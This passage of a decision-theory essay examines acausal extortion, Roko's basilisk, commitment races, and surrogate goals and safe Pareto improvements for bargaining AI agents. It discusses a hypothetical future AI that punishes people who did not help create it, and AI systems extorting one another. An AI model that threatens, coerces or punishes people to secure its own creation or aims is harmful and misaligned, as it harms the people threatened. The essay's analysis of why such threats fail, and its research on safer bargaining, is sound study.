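### Responding to Alice, or to a story about her

Bob's payment is linked to Alice's policy, as the answers of two calculators are linked, only if he pays because of what she would actually do. A man who panics and donates after reading about Roko's post does not meet this condition, because he is responding to a story and would have made the same donation even if no future AI were ever going to punish anyone.

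The distress some people feel about the story is real, but it would not benefit an agent with a policy of punishing unless their behaviour depended on that policy. People sometimes cite this fear as evidence that extortion works. A LessWrong user who found the argument compelling, for example, pointed to the number of people who remain disturbed by it despite every reassurance.

*Slate* claimed in 2014 that the argument is dangerous to people who have committed themselves to timeless decision theory. But a LessWrong commenter pointed out that a person can understand a decision theory thoroughly without implementing it. Bob might explain every step of FDT and still choose as most people do, from habit, emotion and rough guesses about consequences. Someone predicting him would have to model those, and knowing the theory would help only a little. Another commenter said that the threat fails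 because people are lazy, and that nobody changes how much money they put into AI because of it.

Even an agent who really implemented such a theory might not pay. According to LessWrong, nobody has formally shown that any theory in this family gives in to blackmail. Under FDT, for example, the target of Mechanical Blackmail should refuse. Her reasoning requires her to imagine never having received the letter, which may seem odd. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a causal agent also has to imagine something that never happens, because she imagines that she would have proved the predictor wrong if she had acted differently.

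Bob has no letter, only a thought about Alice that he would probably have had if no such agent existed. He therefore lacks even the evidence of a real blackmailer that the letter gave the target in that case.

### Rivals with opposite demands

If Bob decides that some unknown agent may punish him, he still has to decide which agent to obey. One AI might punish people who failed to help create it, while a second AI that opposes the first might punish people who did help. Making one AI more likely makes the other less likely, so Bob cannot satisfy both.

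What matters for his decision is the difference that paying makes:

benefit of paying = [P(punished if he refuses) − P(punished if he pays)] × harm − demand

The three theories differ in how they calculate the probability that Bob is ruined if he refuses and the probability that he is ruined if he pays, but each uses the difference between the two. If Bob thinks there is a 15% chance he will be ruined for refusing and no chance he will be ruined for paying, he expects to save $1,500 by paying $1,000. If he also thinks there is an 8% chance that a rival will ruin him for paying, he expects to save only $700, so he should keep his money.

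This resembles the "many muggers" reply to Pascal's mugging and faces the same objection. The worried LessWrong user accepted that rivals were possible but denied that they cancel out. The simple story, in which an AI wants to exist and punishes people who did not help, seemed more likely to him than one in which an AI punishes people for obeying the first. He thought one could guess something about what future AIs want, just as an amateur who cannot predict a strong chess program's moves can safely predict that it would rather lose a pawn than its queen.

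A commenter answered that people understand the rules of chess and have seen millions of games, but have nothing comparable for bargaining between superintelligences. This seems right, although it doesn't show that the probabilities are equal. With $10,000 at stake, they don't need to be equal for Bob to refuse, since a 7-point difference was not enough to make him pay, but the difference needed shrinks as the threatened harm grows.

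The user who described the alien scenario raised a different objection, that if an alien exists for every possible demand, Bob faces punishment whatever he does. But then no alien has a reason to punish him, because each threatens him to change what he does, and threats that pull him equally in every direction change nothing. A commenter asked how the arrangement could count as blackmail when the victim doesn't know what the blackmailer wants. Rival threats therefore weaken acausal extortion more than they weaken Pascal's mugging. The mugger can state his demand and collect the wallet however many other muggers Pascal imagines, but Alice gets nothing unless Bob happens to single her out.

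Bob could also make threats of his own. A comment on the LessWrong post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* describes Rolf Nelson's idea that people could commit to creating thousands of AIs that simulate the whole situation and punish any AI that tortures simulated people. The poster objected that this means creating thinking beings in order to punish them, which is what made the original threat repellent. Still, if reasoning alone lets a future agent coerce people in the present, it is hard to see why people could not coerce the agent in return.

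### Copies of the target

Under causal decision theory (CDT), Bob can no longer dismiss Alice's threat if he might be one of her simulated copies, because a copy's refusal could cause her to punish it. If Alice demands $1,000 and Bob stands to lose $10,000, he should pay under CDT if he is more than 10% confident that he is a copy whom she will punish for refusing and spare for paying.

Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* describes a threat of this kind. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate's experiences, including reading this message, are exactly like his. If the duplicate does not surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture the duplicate.

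Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, and should therefore surrender. He supports this with the case of Al, who goes to sleep knowing that researchers will duplicate him and will also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. On waking, Al doesn't know how the coin landed or whether he is the original. Elga makes three claims about Al's probability for heads:

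- It should be 10% when he wakes.
- It should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al, because the researchers duplicate him whichever way the coin lands.
- It should still be 10% if he learns only that *either* he is Al and the coin landed heads *or* he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

Only one set of probabilities satisfies all three:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| He is Al | 5% | 45% |
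| He is the duplicate | 5% | 45% |

Each row adds up to 50%, which is Elga's conclusion. He recognises that the last claim is the controversial one, and defends it with a variation in which the researchers let only Al wake after heads and only the duplicate wake after tails. Someone was going to wake with these same experiences either way, so Elga thinks the person learns nothing new about the coin by waking. An objector would say that the person remembers being Al, and should trust his memory and so conclude that the coin landed heads. Elga answers that someone who knows about the duplication has lost his reason to trust that memory.

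Some critics say that this defence assumes its conclusion. Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, compares it to a well-known mistake in the Monty Hall problem, where a game show host who knows where the prize is opens a losing door, and the contestant wrongly thinks that switching to the other closed door would not improve her chances. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that principles of this sort usually confuse uncertainty with knowing the odds, and that they lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases.

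The threat can work even if Dr. Evil's probability of being the duplicate is below one half. If torture is much worse than giving up his plans, a 10% chance would be reason enough to surrender. To defend refusing, a critic has to show that Dr. Evil may give the possibility far less weight than that, or no definite weight at all.

Bob's position is weaker evidence for a threat than Dr. Evil's, because no honest informant has told him that copies exist. Elga applies his principle only to people in the same possible world, and he calls it absurd to think that one should be as confident of being a brain in a vat as of living an ordinary life. His principle therefore leaves it to Bob to decide how likely a world with copies is. If Bob gives that world a probability r, and Alice runs N copies in it, then his probability of being a copy is

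r × N ÷ (N + 1)

which is always less than r. If r is one in a million, running a billion copies does not get Alice past one in a million.

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* argues that the number of copies should raise r itself. It uses Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, roughly that one should reason as if one were a random member of all observers. Suppose only one person in 10,000 ever considers whether to obey such a threat. If the world is as it appears, Bob had a one in 10,000 chance of being such a person, but if somebody has filled the universe with simulated people considering that question, he was almost certain to be one. Since he is considering it, he should multiply the odds of the simulated universe by about 10,000.

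The result depends on the odds Bob started with. If he began by giving the simulated universe one chance in a billion, he should now give it about one in 100,000. The same reasoning multiplies the odds of a universe full of simulated people who get a reward for refusing. The poster conceded that it favours any hypothesis on which most observers think as he does, and later doubted the argument altogether, because on either hypothesis exactly one observer is him.

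Copies also don't explain why Alice would punish. The Force wanted the real Dr. Evil to read its message and surrender. A simulated Bob, however, has no real money to give Alice, and torturing him uses her resources, so she gains only if the original Bob elsewhere pays because of her policy. The poster suggested that she might punish because she fears that she is a simulation herself and that someone will punish her if she doesn't. A commenter replied that an agent who believed this would try to placate its own supposed jailer and would have little reason to bother with people who died long before.

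Elga was also uneasy that his conclusion could make the fate of the Earth depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself beforehand by installing brains in his base, each with experiences identical to his own, and arranging to have each one tortured if it surrendered. With 200 of them, he would be about 99% confident that he was one of these brains, so he should not surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. In the acausal case, the number of brains on each side is whatever Bob imagines it to be.

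### Why trade without contact is easier

Acausal trade requires much of the same modelling and can also fail because of bluffing. If two strangers face the same choice as the psychological twins, each would like to defect while the other cooperates, believing that both will cooperate. Neither can safely cooperate without knowing a good deal about how the other decides.

But both players have a reason to gain that knowledge and make themselves easy to understand, because both do better if they succeed. In Bob's dealings with Alice, only she has such a reason. If he understands her well enough for the threat to work, he loses at least $1,000. If he never thinks about her, or does so only vaguely, she has nothing to gain from him and he keeps his money.

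One can accept that acausal trade might be possible between suitable agents without accepting that acausal extortion works on people. But the two are hard to separate completely, because an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise that leaves it worse off can also bind itself to carry out a threat that does. Yudkowsky claimed in 2010 that there is an obvious equilibrium in which agents make all the beneficial trades and ignore all the blackmail. He admitted that he could not prove this formally, and according to LessWrong, nobody has yet found a satisfactory definition of an equilibrium without blackmail.

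Andrew Critch expects that distant agents would mostly rely on short proofs about what they could all agree to, because detailed simulations take a lot of computation. If so, it is more accurate to picture a large society whose members have worked out some common norms than an isolated extorter facing an isolated target. Critics have asked whether those norms would protect humans, who could contribute little to the society. Perhaps they would not, but beings who cannot take part in acausal bargaining are also poor targets for threats that depend on it.

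### Distress, and the reasons moderators give

LessWrong's moderators say about once a month a new user arrives who is frightened of Roko's basilisk or something like it. Other users explain why it doesn't work, the newcomer thinks of an exception they didn't address, and the exchange starts again. One moderator concludes that many of these people are caught in a loop of anxiety that no explanation will end. He recommends sleep, exercise, time with friends and, if they remain distressed, a therapist. He also says he knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't worried about extortion.

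The moderator's main reason for thinking that people are safe is the one Yudkowsky gave in 2014. To make a specific conditional deal with a superintelligence, Bob would have to simulate it in great detail, which the moderator guesses would take a brain the size of a planet. Vaguely imagining a future AI is not such a simulation. The moderator adds that if thinking about acausal extortion is dangerous, one should stop, and if it is harmless, worrying about it wastes time. Some readers found this dismissive because it is practical advice and not an argument that the threat is empty. But the advice is sound on either assumption, unlike the newcomers' approach of looking for one more refutation.

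### Resolving to ignore every such threat

Many people on the forum recommend a simpler answer, which is to resolve never to give in to blackmail of any kind. This did not satisfy the worried user, who wanted a single clear reason not to worry, stronger than the usual reasons for refusing a Pascal's mugger. He thought each standard reply could be answered in turn, without the argument ever reaching an irrefutable reason. The user with the alien scenario similarly complained that people cannot commit themselves to anything with complete certainty. Someone who has already thought hard about the threat may also fear that he made his resolution too late.

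One commenter answered that whether acausal extortion works depends on what people choose to do, because they create the incentive for it by acting on such thoughts and can decline to. That is reasonable advice for someone who has a choice about it, but it will not satisfy a person who wants a guarantee about what every copy of him would do.

Such a resolution also has to specify what it covers. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* raises this difficulty for a machine that wants to alter its own goals so that it never gives in to blackmail. The machine might still want to bribe some enemies to become allies, and it is hard to write a rule that forbids paying blackmailers but allows bribes. Bob has the additional problem that Alice never sends him a proposal. Before applying his rule, he has to decide whether the arrangement he has imagined is a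 threat or an offer, and he and Alice have not agreed on a default to measure it against.

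## Whether refusing to pay stops threats from being made

Refusing protects a target only from blackmailers who care whether the target would refuse. In Counterfactual Blackmail the researcher does care, because she releases her virus only when she expects the agent to pay her $100 million. Other blackmailers might strike anyway. Suppose that a fraction q of them strike whatever the target's policy is, and that the rest strike only targets who would pay. The sums below come from Soares and Fallenstein, but the calculation is an addition to their case and does not appear in their paper. An agent that would pay loses $100 million to any blackmailer. An agent that would refuse loses $150 million to those who strike regardless and nothing to the others. The average losses, in millions of dollars, are:

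Pay: 100

Refuse: q × 150

Refusing is better only if q, the share of blackmailers who strike regardless, is below 2/3. If half do, refusing costs 75 on average. If nine in ten do, it costs 135, and the agent should adopt a policy of paying.

The rule for blackmailers who misjudge their targets had the same form. Unlike misjudging a target, however, striking regardless can be a deliberate choice. The table shows each policy's payoffs to the agent and the researcher, in millions.

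| | She strikes only payers | She strikes everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | agent −100, researcher +100 | agent −100, researcher +100 |
| Agent refuses | 0 for both | −150 for both |

If the agent's policy is fixed, the researcher never gains by striking everyone, and she loses $150 million if the agent refuses. She profits from striking everyone only if the agent learns of her policy and switches from refusing to paying. The agent does best if she instead learns that it refuses and leaves it alone.

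### Two drivers without steering wheels

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what may happen when both sides see this. His simplest example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and whoever swerves loses face. With payoffs that the writer Mikhail Samin uses, and with Alice and Bob as the drivers, the game looks like this:

| | Bob swerves | Bob drives straight |
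|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 0 for both | Alice −1, Bob 5 |
| Alice drives straight | Alice 5, Bob −1 | −100 for both |

If Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window where Bob can see it, he can only swerve or crash, so he swerves and she gets 5. Bob could have done the same to her. A contest like this, where each agent gains by binding itself before considering what the other will do, is called a commitment race. If both drivers throw out their wheels at once, they crash and each gets −100.

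A policy of never paying deters an extorter only if she lets it influence her own policy. If Bob commits to ignoring Alice's threats, Alice can commit to disregarding his refusal. She has as much reason to avoid being influenced by him as he has to avoid being influenced by her.

Kokotajlo restricts the problem to agents who are consequentialists in a narrow sense. They look only at the expected consequences of their acts, not at whether someone's past malice produced their options. Such agents are "bullies", because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. A child who reasons this way might still refuse to give a bully his lunch money, to avoid more bullying later, but that reason disappears when the stakes are high or nobody else is watching.

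According to *The Commitment Races problem*, being first in the race depends on what each agent knew about the other when it chose, and has little to do with clock time. An agent gives way to the commitments it already knows about, so it wants to commit before it learns of any. If distant agents can follow one another's reasoning, as in acausal bargaining, they cannot bluff, and the pressure to commit before thinking further is even greater.

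Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent may commit too early to see the crash coming and choose a better commitment. Agents would all be better off if everyone learned more before committing, he says, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest, so they may bind themselves while they are still rather foolish. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was lucky that she could not make the threat binding.

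### Paying just rarely enough

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents who act "like idiots" when they meet someone who seems committed. He illustrated this with the Ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, and the proposer demands $6. If the responder always accepts, he invites such demands. If he always refuses, he gives up $4 every time. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6:

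(slightly under 5/6) × $6 = slightly under $5

The proposer does a little worse than if she had asked for $5, so the demand does not pay. The same rule covers larger demands:

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts with probability | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | just under 5/6 | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| $9 | just under 5/9 | just under $5 | about $0.56 |

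The responder uses these probabilities whether or not the proposer claims to have bound herself. The proposer therefore gains nothing by committing first, and the responder still gets something from most unfair offers.

Samin extends the idea to threats. In the game of Chicken above, a fair arrangement would be to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth 2 to each driver on average. If Alice instead commits herself to driving straight, Bob should swerve about 97% of the time:

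0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85

That is less than the 2 she could have got by tossing the coin. Bob averages about −4, which is far better than the −100 he would get by always driving straight at someone who will not swerve.

One can apply the same reasoning to the virus, although Samin doesn't. If the agent pays 60% of the time, the researcher can expect to break even by striking, because 0.6 × $100 million equals 0.4 × $150 million. If the agent pays slightly less often, the researcher can expect to lose money. A blackmailer who responds to incentives will then leave the agent alone, while one who strikes regardless will cost it about $120 million on average, compared with $150 million if it always refused. This mixed policy is better than always paying as long as q is below about 5/6, so it remains better at a higher proportion of undeterrable blackmailers than a flat refusal does.

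How much the mixed policy saves depends on how much the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. Pressing the button costs Alice only $500, so threatening Bob becomes profitable if he pays her $1,000 demand more than a third of the time. If he pays slightly less often than that, he loses about $7,000 on average against an Alice who always carries out her threat, which is not much better than the $10,000 he would lose by always refusing. If pressing the button cost her nothing, he could never pay, because any chance of payment would make the threat profitable. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse. This would apply to most cases of acausal extortion, since Bob can hardly know how much an agent he has never met would lose by punishing him.

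### Two ideas of what is fair

Yudkowsky's rule depends on which outcome is fair, and the two sides may disagree about that. Kokotajlo imagines two agents who each resolve to punish bullies heavily. One thinks bullying means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other thinks it means demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

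Both are respectable standards in game theory. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same share of the most it could have hoped to get. They often agree, but not always. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $10, and Bob has no use for more than $5:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $6.67 | $3.33 |

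Alice demands $6.67 and Bob demands $5, which adds up to more than the money available. Neither is trying to exploit the other, but each sees the other as a bully.

Yudkowsky's rule at least prevents the war, since it never calls for retaliation. Bob accepts Alice's demand slightly less than 75% of the time, and Alice can understand his refusals as honest disagreement and has no reason to resent them. But they will keep losing the whole $10 about one time in four unless somebody's idea of fairness changes. One of Samin's readers asked whether people should revise their idea of fairness after many rejections. If they do, a stubborn partner can train them to accept less. Samin thought children who play together might reasonably converge, but that an adult dealing with "true aliens" probably should not revise at all. The reader also pointed out that real bargains have many more dimensions than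 the division of $10. Ideas of fairness could then differ so much that the policy would do almost as badly as never giving in.

### Agents that behave like rocks

A commenter on Samin's proposal raised a different difficulty. If a boulder rolls towards your car, you swerve rather than work out a probability with which to drive into it, because refusing to swerve doesn't make boulders roll at you less often. An extorter therefore has a reason to make herself resemble a boulder, or to avoid modelling other people at all.

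Samin answered that it matters why the boulder is there. If it would have rolled down the hill anyway, swerving encourages nobody. If someone turned herself into a boulder because she expected people to swerve, the boulder is a threat, and the target should treat it like any other threat. This distinction is right in principle, and it fits functional decision theory, in which the target considers what depends on its decision procedure. But the driver has to tell the two kinds of boulder apart in time, and an extorter will try to make that difficult. Another reader noted that the extorter need not change herself. She can send a representative with no authority to negotiate, as companies do when they put a customer service worker between themselves and an angry customer.

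The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) claims that rock-like agents have no power in acausal trade. Either they are too stupid to take part, like actual rocks, or more intelligent beings committed themselves and then made them, in which case other agents are really dealing with the makers. This argument works if the makers took into account how targets respond, but it does not help against a maker who committed early on the mistaken assumption that most targets pay.

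Critics also find this missing from the probabilistic reply. Alice would be foolish to commit to an unfair demand once she knows that Bob follows Yudkowsky's rule, but she may have committed before she knew anything about him. Carrying out her threat is then the unlucky result of a policy that seemed sensible when she adopted it, much as a target's refusal can be. Kokotajlo accepts that someone who never gives in to threats cannot be exploited by them, in the sense that nobody profits, but he adds that such a person may still suffer a great deal.

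One point in the target's favor is that targets can cooperate, since each benefits when others refuse, while extorters compete for the same victims. Kokotajlo also expects most agents to have picked up some resistance to bullying from evolution or culture, so an extorter who commits herself blindly will get into many damaging fights. These are reasons to expect q in the opening calculation to be low. They seem plausible, but nobody has shown that they push q below 2/3, or whatever the threshold is in a given case.

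Wei Dai, who introduced updateless decision theory, is less confident than Yudkowsky that a solution exists. He wrote that he had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and had seen others get stuck about where he had. He could follow what Yudkowsky would do in the Ultimatum game but did not know how to turn it into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural issue he could not resolve, and said he had been describing what a solution must be like.

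Agents who can communicate have other options. They could replace rigid demands with conditional ones. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes an agent that demands everything from a counterpart who would eventually accept this, but otherwise insists on no more than half. Another proposal sets a common deadline before which every commitment remains tentative. Each party submits a sealed final decision, and no party can prove beforehand that it won't back down. Committing first then brings no advantage, but the procedure needs someone to run it, and agents with no contact have nobody to do this.

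### Learning or committing

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that commitment races reveal a general limit of updatelessness. If an agent lets its action depend on a fact, it can choose the action that suits that fact. But anyone who controls the fact, or can predict how the agent will respond to it, has some influence over the agent. An agent that ignores the fact avoids this influence but loses the benefit of knowing it. Soto thinks agents face this choice with every piece of information, and that no single rule settles every case.

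In Chicken, Bob might decide to watch Alice and drive straight only if she swerves. He will never crash, but if Alice knows his plan, she will drive straight and he will always lose. If he instead commits to driving straight whatever she does, he may frighten her into swerving, or he may die in a crash.

Bob can learn about Alice by looking at her, but also by thinking about what a person in her position would probably do. He may suspect that if he thinks any longer, he will realise that she is bound to drive straight, and will then feel compelled to swerve. So he has a reason to stop thinking and commit to driving straight now, based on whatever vague opinions he has. If Alice reasons the same way and each thinks the other is likely to swerve, they crash. Each has chosen the policy that looked best by their own prior, as updateless decision theory recommends.

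Soto argues that if Bob learned everything and decided afterwards what to use, he would only move the problem to that later decision. If the decision depends on what he has learned, Alice can influence him through it, and if it doesn't, he isn't using the information.

This picture did not match Yudkowsky's understanding of updatelessness. He thought an updateless agent never needs to fear information, because it responds to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. In his view, learning could harm the agent only if someone punished it for knowing things and was worse off for doing so.

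Soto agreed with the definition and said he had described agents as "scared" to learn to simplify the idea for lay readers. An updateless agent can take in any information, but it must decide from its prior which information will affect its actions, and two agents with different priors may make choices that lead to a crash. Yudkowsky's description does not rule this out, because each agent's earlier self may have wanted it to drive straight.

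Yudkowsky and Soto disagree mostly about whether very capable agents would start with compatible priors or ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky has long suspected that two fully rational agents who know each other well can find something better than mutual defection. Soto doubts that intelligence is enough. He points out that getting better at Go helps a player beat a given opponent but doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of herself. More intelligent agents may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get slightly more than their share. This doesn't prove that they will fail to cooperate, and Soto allows that agents in the real world may find most kinds of thinking safe enough.

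One reader suggested that an agent should update on the results of its own calculations but not on its observations. The agent would then never put itself at a disadvantage, by its own standards, by thinking, although it would refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging based on a digit of pi once it had worked out the digit. Soto answered that other agents might still try to gain by making commitments before doing the same calculations, and that nothing guarantees they will stop trying.

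### Revising the prior

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose another way to soften the trade-off, which is to let an agent correct a prior that omitted a possibility it had never thought of. For example, a player in a board game may be unaware of a crucial rule. A closed-minded agent sticks to its plan when it discovers the rule, while an open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of. It then switches to the policy that is best by that prior, as far as its past acts allow.

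Their example is another game of Chicken, in which Bob faces a driver who can predict him perfectly. (They call the predicted driver Alice.) A crash costs Bob 10, and swerving while the other drives straight costs him 1. If he drives straight and the other swerves, he loses nothing. An ordinary predictor drives straight if she foresees that Bob will give way, and swerves if she foresees that he won't. But there may also be a "crazy" driver who goes straight whatever Bob's policy is. If p is the prior probability of meeting the crazy driver, Bob's average losses are:

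Always drive straight: p × 10

Give way to anyone who drives straight: 1

He should drive straight if p is below 1/10. This is the same condition as for the virus, with p in place of q and different stakes.

Now suppose Bob has never thought of crazy drivers. He plans to drive straight and is sure that the other driver will swerve. When she keeps coming, he thinks of crazy drivers and concludes that he should have given them a prior probability of, say, one half. Under that prior, driving straight would lose him 5 on average, so he swerves.

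An ordinary updater would swerve simply because the other car is coming, however rare crazy drivers are. Bob swerves only because his revised prior puts the probability of a crazy driver above 1/10. At 1/100, he would have kept going. This difference still may not protect him, because an ordinary predictor can foresee his reasoning and drive straight to make him think of crazy drivers. Bob then loses 1 to someone who would have swerved if Bob had been more stubborn.

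Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider an agent that revises its policy except where this would make it exploitable. Such an agent will crash into the crazy driver even though it now thinks its policy was a mistake. They prove that in some cases no agent can both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation, and they choose to follow the best policy. If Bob believes that half of all drivers are crazy, it is hard to see why he should risk his life to avoid losing a little to the other half. But anyone who can influence his belief then stands to gain by doing so, and a blackmailer with the virus would have a strong reason to persuade targets that q is above 2/3.

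They also leave open whether an open-minded agent would want to stay open-minded. A closed-minded policy may be easier for others to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. If so, open-minded agents may have a reason to become closed-minded early, which would restart the race to commit first.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* goes further than the original proposal for open-mindedness. One of the proposal's originators commented that they meant an agent to revise its prior when it became aware of new possibilities or had reflected on how to choose a prior. Demski's idea is to let the prior gradually absorb ordinary facts too, which would eventually stop the agent from paying Omega but could lead it to pay a blackmailer. Suppose a blackmailer inflicts the same damage every week until the target pays. An agent whose prior eventually absorbs the fact that she has struck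 will at some point start paying, so she can count on being paid if she is patient enough. If the agent learned more slowly, she would have to keep attacking for longer.

### Making carried-out threats less harmful

Refusal may not deter every threat, so it could also help to reduce the damage threats do when someone carries them out. Caspar Oesterheld had an idea for how to do this in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann published it the next year under the name "surrogate goals". The center is a research organisation that studies how to prevent conflict between advanced AI systems.

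The idea is easiest to apply when someone appoints an agent to make decisions for him. Suppose Bob's agent protects his $10,000, and Bob also gives it the goal of protecting a worthless painting exactly as if it were worth $10,000 to him. Destroying the painting would cost Alice $500, the same as pressing her button. Whichever of the two she threatens, the agent gives in to her $1,000 demand four times out of five. When it refuses, she carries out the threat.

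| | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| She threatens the money | $700 | $2,800 |
| She threatens the painting | $700 | $800 |

Alice does equally well either way, and Bob saves $2,000. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni 2026) describes how Bob can give her a reason to choose the painting, by making the agent care about it slightly more than about the money. Unlike a commitment never to pay, this takes nothing from Alice, so she has no reason to commit in advance to ignoring it. Bob also doesn't have to estimate q or decide what would be fair.

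But Alice must believe that the agent really has this goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries to make an agent built on a large language model respond the same way to a threat against either goal. An easier approach would change how the agent responds to threats against the original goal, so if Alice overlooked the painting and threatened the money, Bob's agent might handle that threat worse than before.

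Surrogate goals are an example of what Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. Another example is an agreement to abide by the result of a simulated war, instead of fighting a real one, if talks fail. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent. The parties make the same demands and may still fail to agree, but failure does them less harm.

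That would help even in a commitment race. DiGiovanni imagines two agents who each lock in a demand for 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. A safe Pareto improvement limits what they lose because their demands are incompatible, though it does not tell them how to divide the resource. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) constructs strategies that "renegotiate" whenever the original ones would lead to a wasteful outcome. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, if all the players adopt such strategies, each gets at least as much as in the trade it likes least. In Samin's game of Chicken, a driver who gives way completely gets −1, so two stubborn drivers would get at least −1 each instead of −100.

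The main difficulty is moral hazard. Once Bob stands to lose only a worthless painting if a threat is carried out, he would like his agent to refuse more often. If Alice foresees this, she will go back to threatening the money. She may therefore agree to the arrangement only if it does not make Bob bargain harder. DiGiovanni distinguishes two versions of this condition. Under participation independence, Bob demands what he would have demanded if Alice had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, he demands what he would have demanded if he had known beforehand that she would not take part. Suppose a bargainer demands 60% whether or not his counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had he known beforehand that she would not. He satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence, because he raised his demand in the hope that she would take part.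 DiGiovanni does not claim to know whether foreknowledge independence, the stricter condition, is necessary.

The 2024 result also assumes that the agents commit independently, that each can verify how the other would have responded to different commitments, and that neither expects the other to bargain harder against agents that use these strategies. Even then, the agents might favour different improvements and have to bargain over which to adopt. These assumptions are much more realistic for programs that can read each other's code than for people.

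Some recent work looks for improvements with weaker requirements. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers how a friend of Alice and Bob should choose between two games for them to play when nobody knows how they will play either one. If the friend can match the outcomes of the two games and show that one game always turns out at least as well for both players, she can choose that game without predicting who will win. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can check only afterward, and derives how the outcomes of different games correspond by assuming that players treat games with the same structure alike.

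In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) have the players bargain with meaningless tokens and commit to real acts according to how the token game ends. The token game has the same strategic structure as the original, so the players should expect to play it the same way, but every outcome is better for them. Such a game often cannot be built from the original acts alone, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players destroy some of their own winnings, pay each other, or make insurance-like contracts with an outsider. They report that these methods do substantially better in experiments than earlier ones.

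DiGiovanni suspects that surrogate goals work only if they are in place before any other bargaining commitment. If Bob substitutes the painting for the money after fixing how often his agent will refuse, Alice may suspect that he chose a tough policy because he knew he would not bear the consequences. So Bob has a reason to act early here too, although here it does not require him to harm anyone. If Alice has no contact with Bob, she would also have to know about the painting. But if she can model Bob well enough to extort him, she can presumably work out what his agent cares about.

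## What happens when tiny probabilities and linked decisions combine

A policy of refusing threats works against some blackmailers. It also helps against Yudkowsky's stranger, but only up to a certain number of threatened lives.

The calculation that shows this is an addition to the literature and does not come from any of the authors discussed so far. It applies the reasoning about the virus to muggers. Suppose a woman is choosing a policy for strangers who demand five dollars and threaten to kill H people. The strangers fall into three groups:

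- Bluffers have no unusual powers. Nearly all the strangers are bluffers.
- Selective muggers have real powers but threaten only people they expect to pay. Let r be the probability that a stranger is one of these.
- Indiscriminate muggers also have real powers, but they threaten everybody and kill H people whenever someone refuses. Let s be their probability.

If her policy is to pay, each stranger costs her five dollars. At Wilkinson's price of $2,000 a life, that is worth a four-hundredth of a life, which we can call c. If her policy is to refuse, the bluffers cost her nothing and the selective muggers never approach her. The indiscriminate muggers still cost her s × H lives on average, so refusing is better only if

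s < c ÷ H

This is the same condition as for the virus, the demand divided by the damage. There the ratio was 2/3. Here it shrinks towards zero as the mugger names larger numbers. Suppose r is one in a quadrillion and s is a million times smaller:

| People threatened | Loss that refusal deters (r × H) | Loss that remains (s × H) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.001 lives | a billionth of a life | refuse |
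| 1 quintillion | 1,000 lives | 0.001 lives | refuse |
| 1 septillion (10²⁴) | 1 billion lives | 1,000 lives | pay |

In the first row, she should refuse even if refusing deters nobody. In the second, she should refuse only because refusing deters muggers. In the third, deterrence removes all but a millionth of the danger, but what remains still far outweighs five dollars. The mugger could offset a stronger deterrent by making a larger threat.

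Deterrence therefore has to be combined with either a ceiling on utility or a prior that makes s fall as fast as H rises, as the leverage penalty does. Deterrence also makes a ceiling easier to accept, because the ceiling can be higher. With the probabilities in the table, deterrence raises the highest ceiling at which the woman can safely refuse every mugger from 2.5 trillion lives to 2.5 quintillion, so she can count far more people in full.

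None of this helps Pascal in Bostrom's version, where the mugger makes an offer instead of a threat. If a real benefactor approaches only people who would accept, a policy of refusing keeps him away.

### Worlds that never drop out

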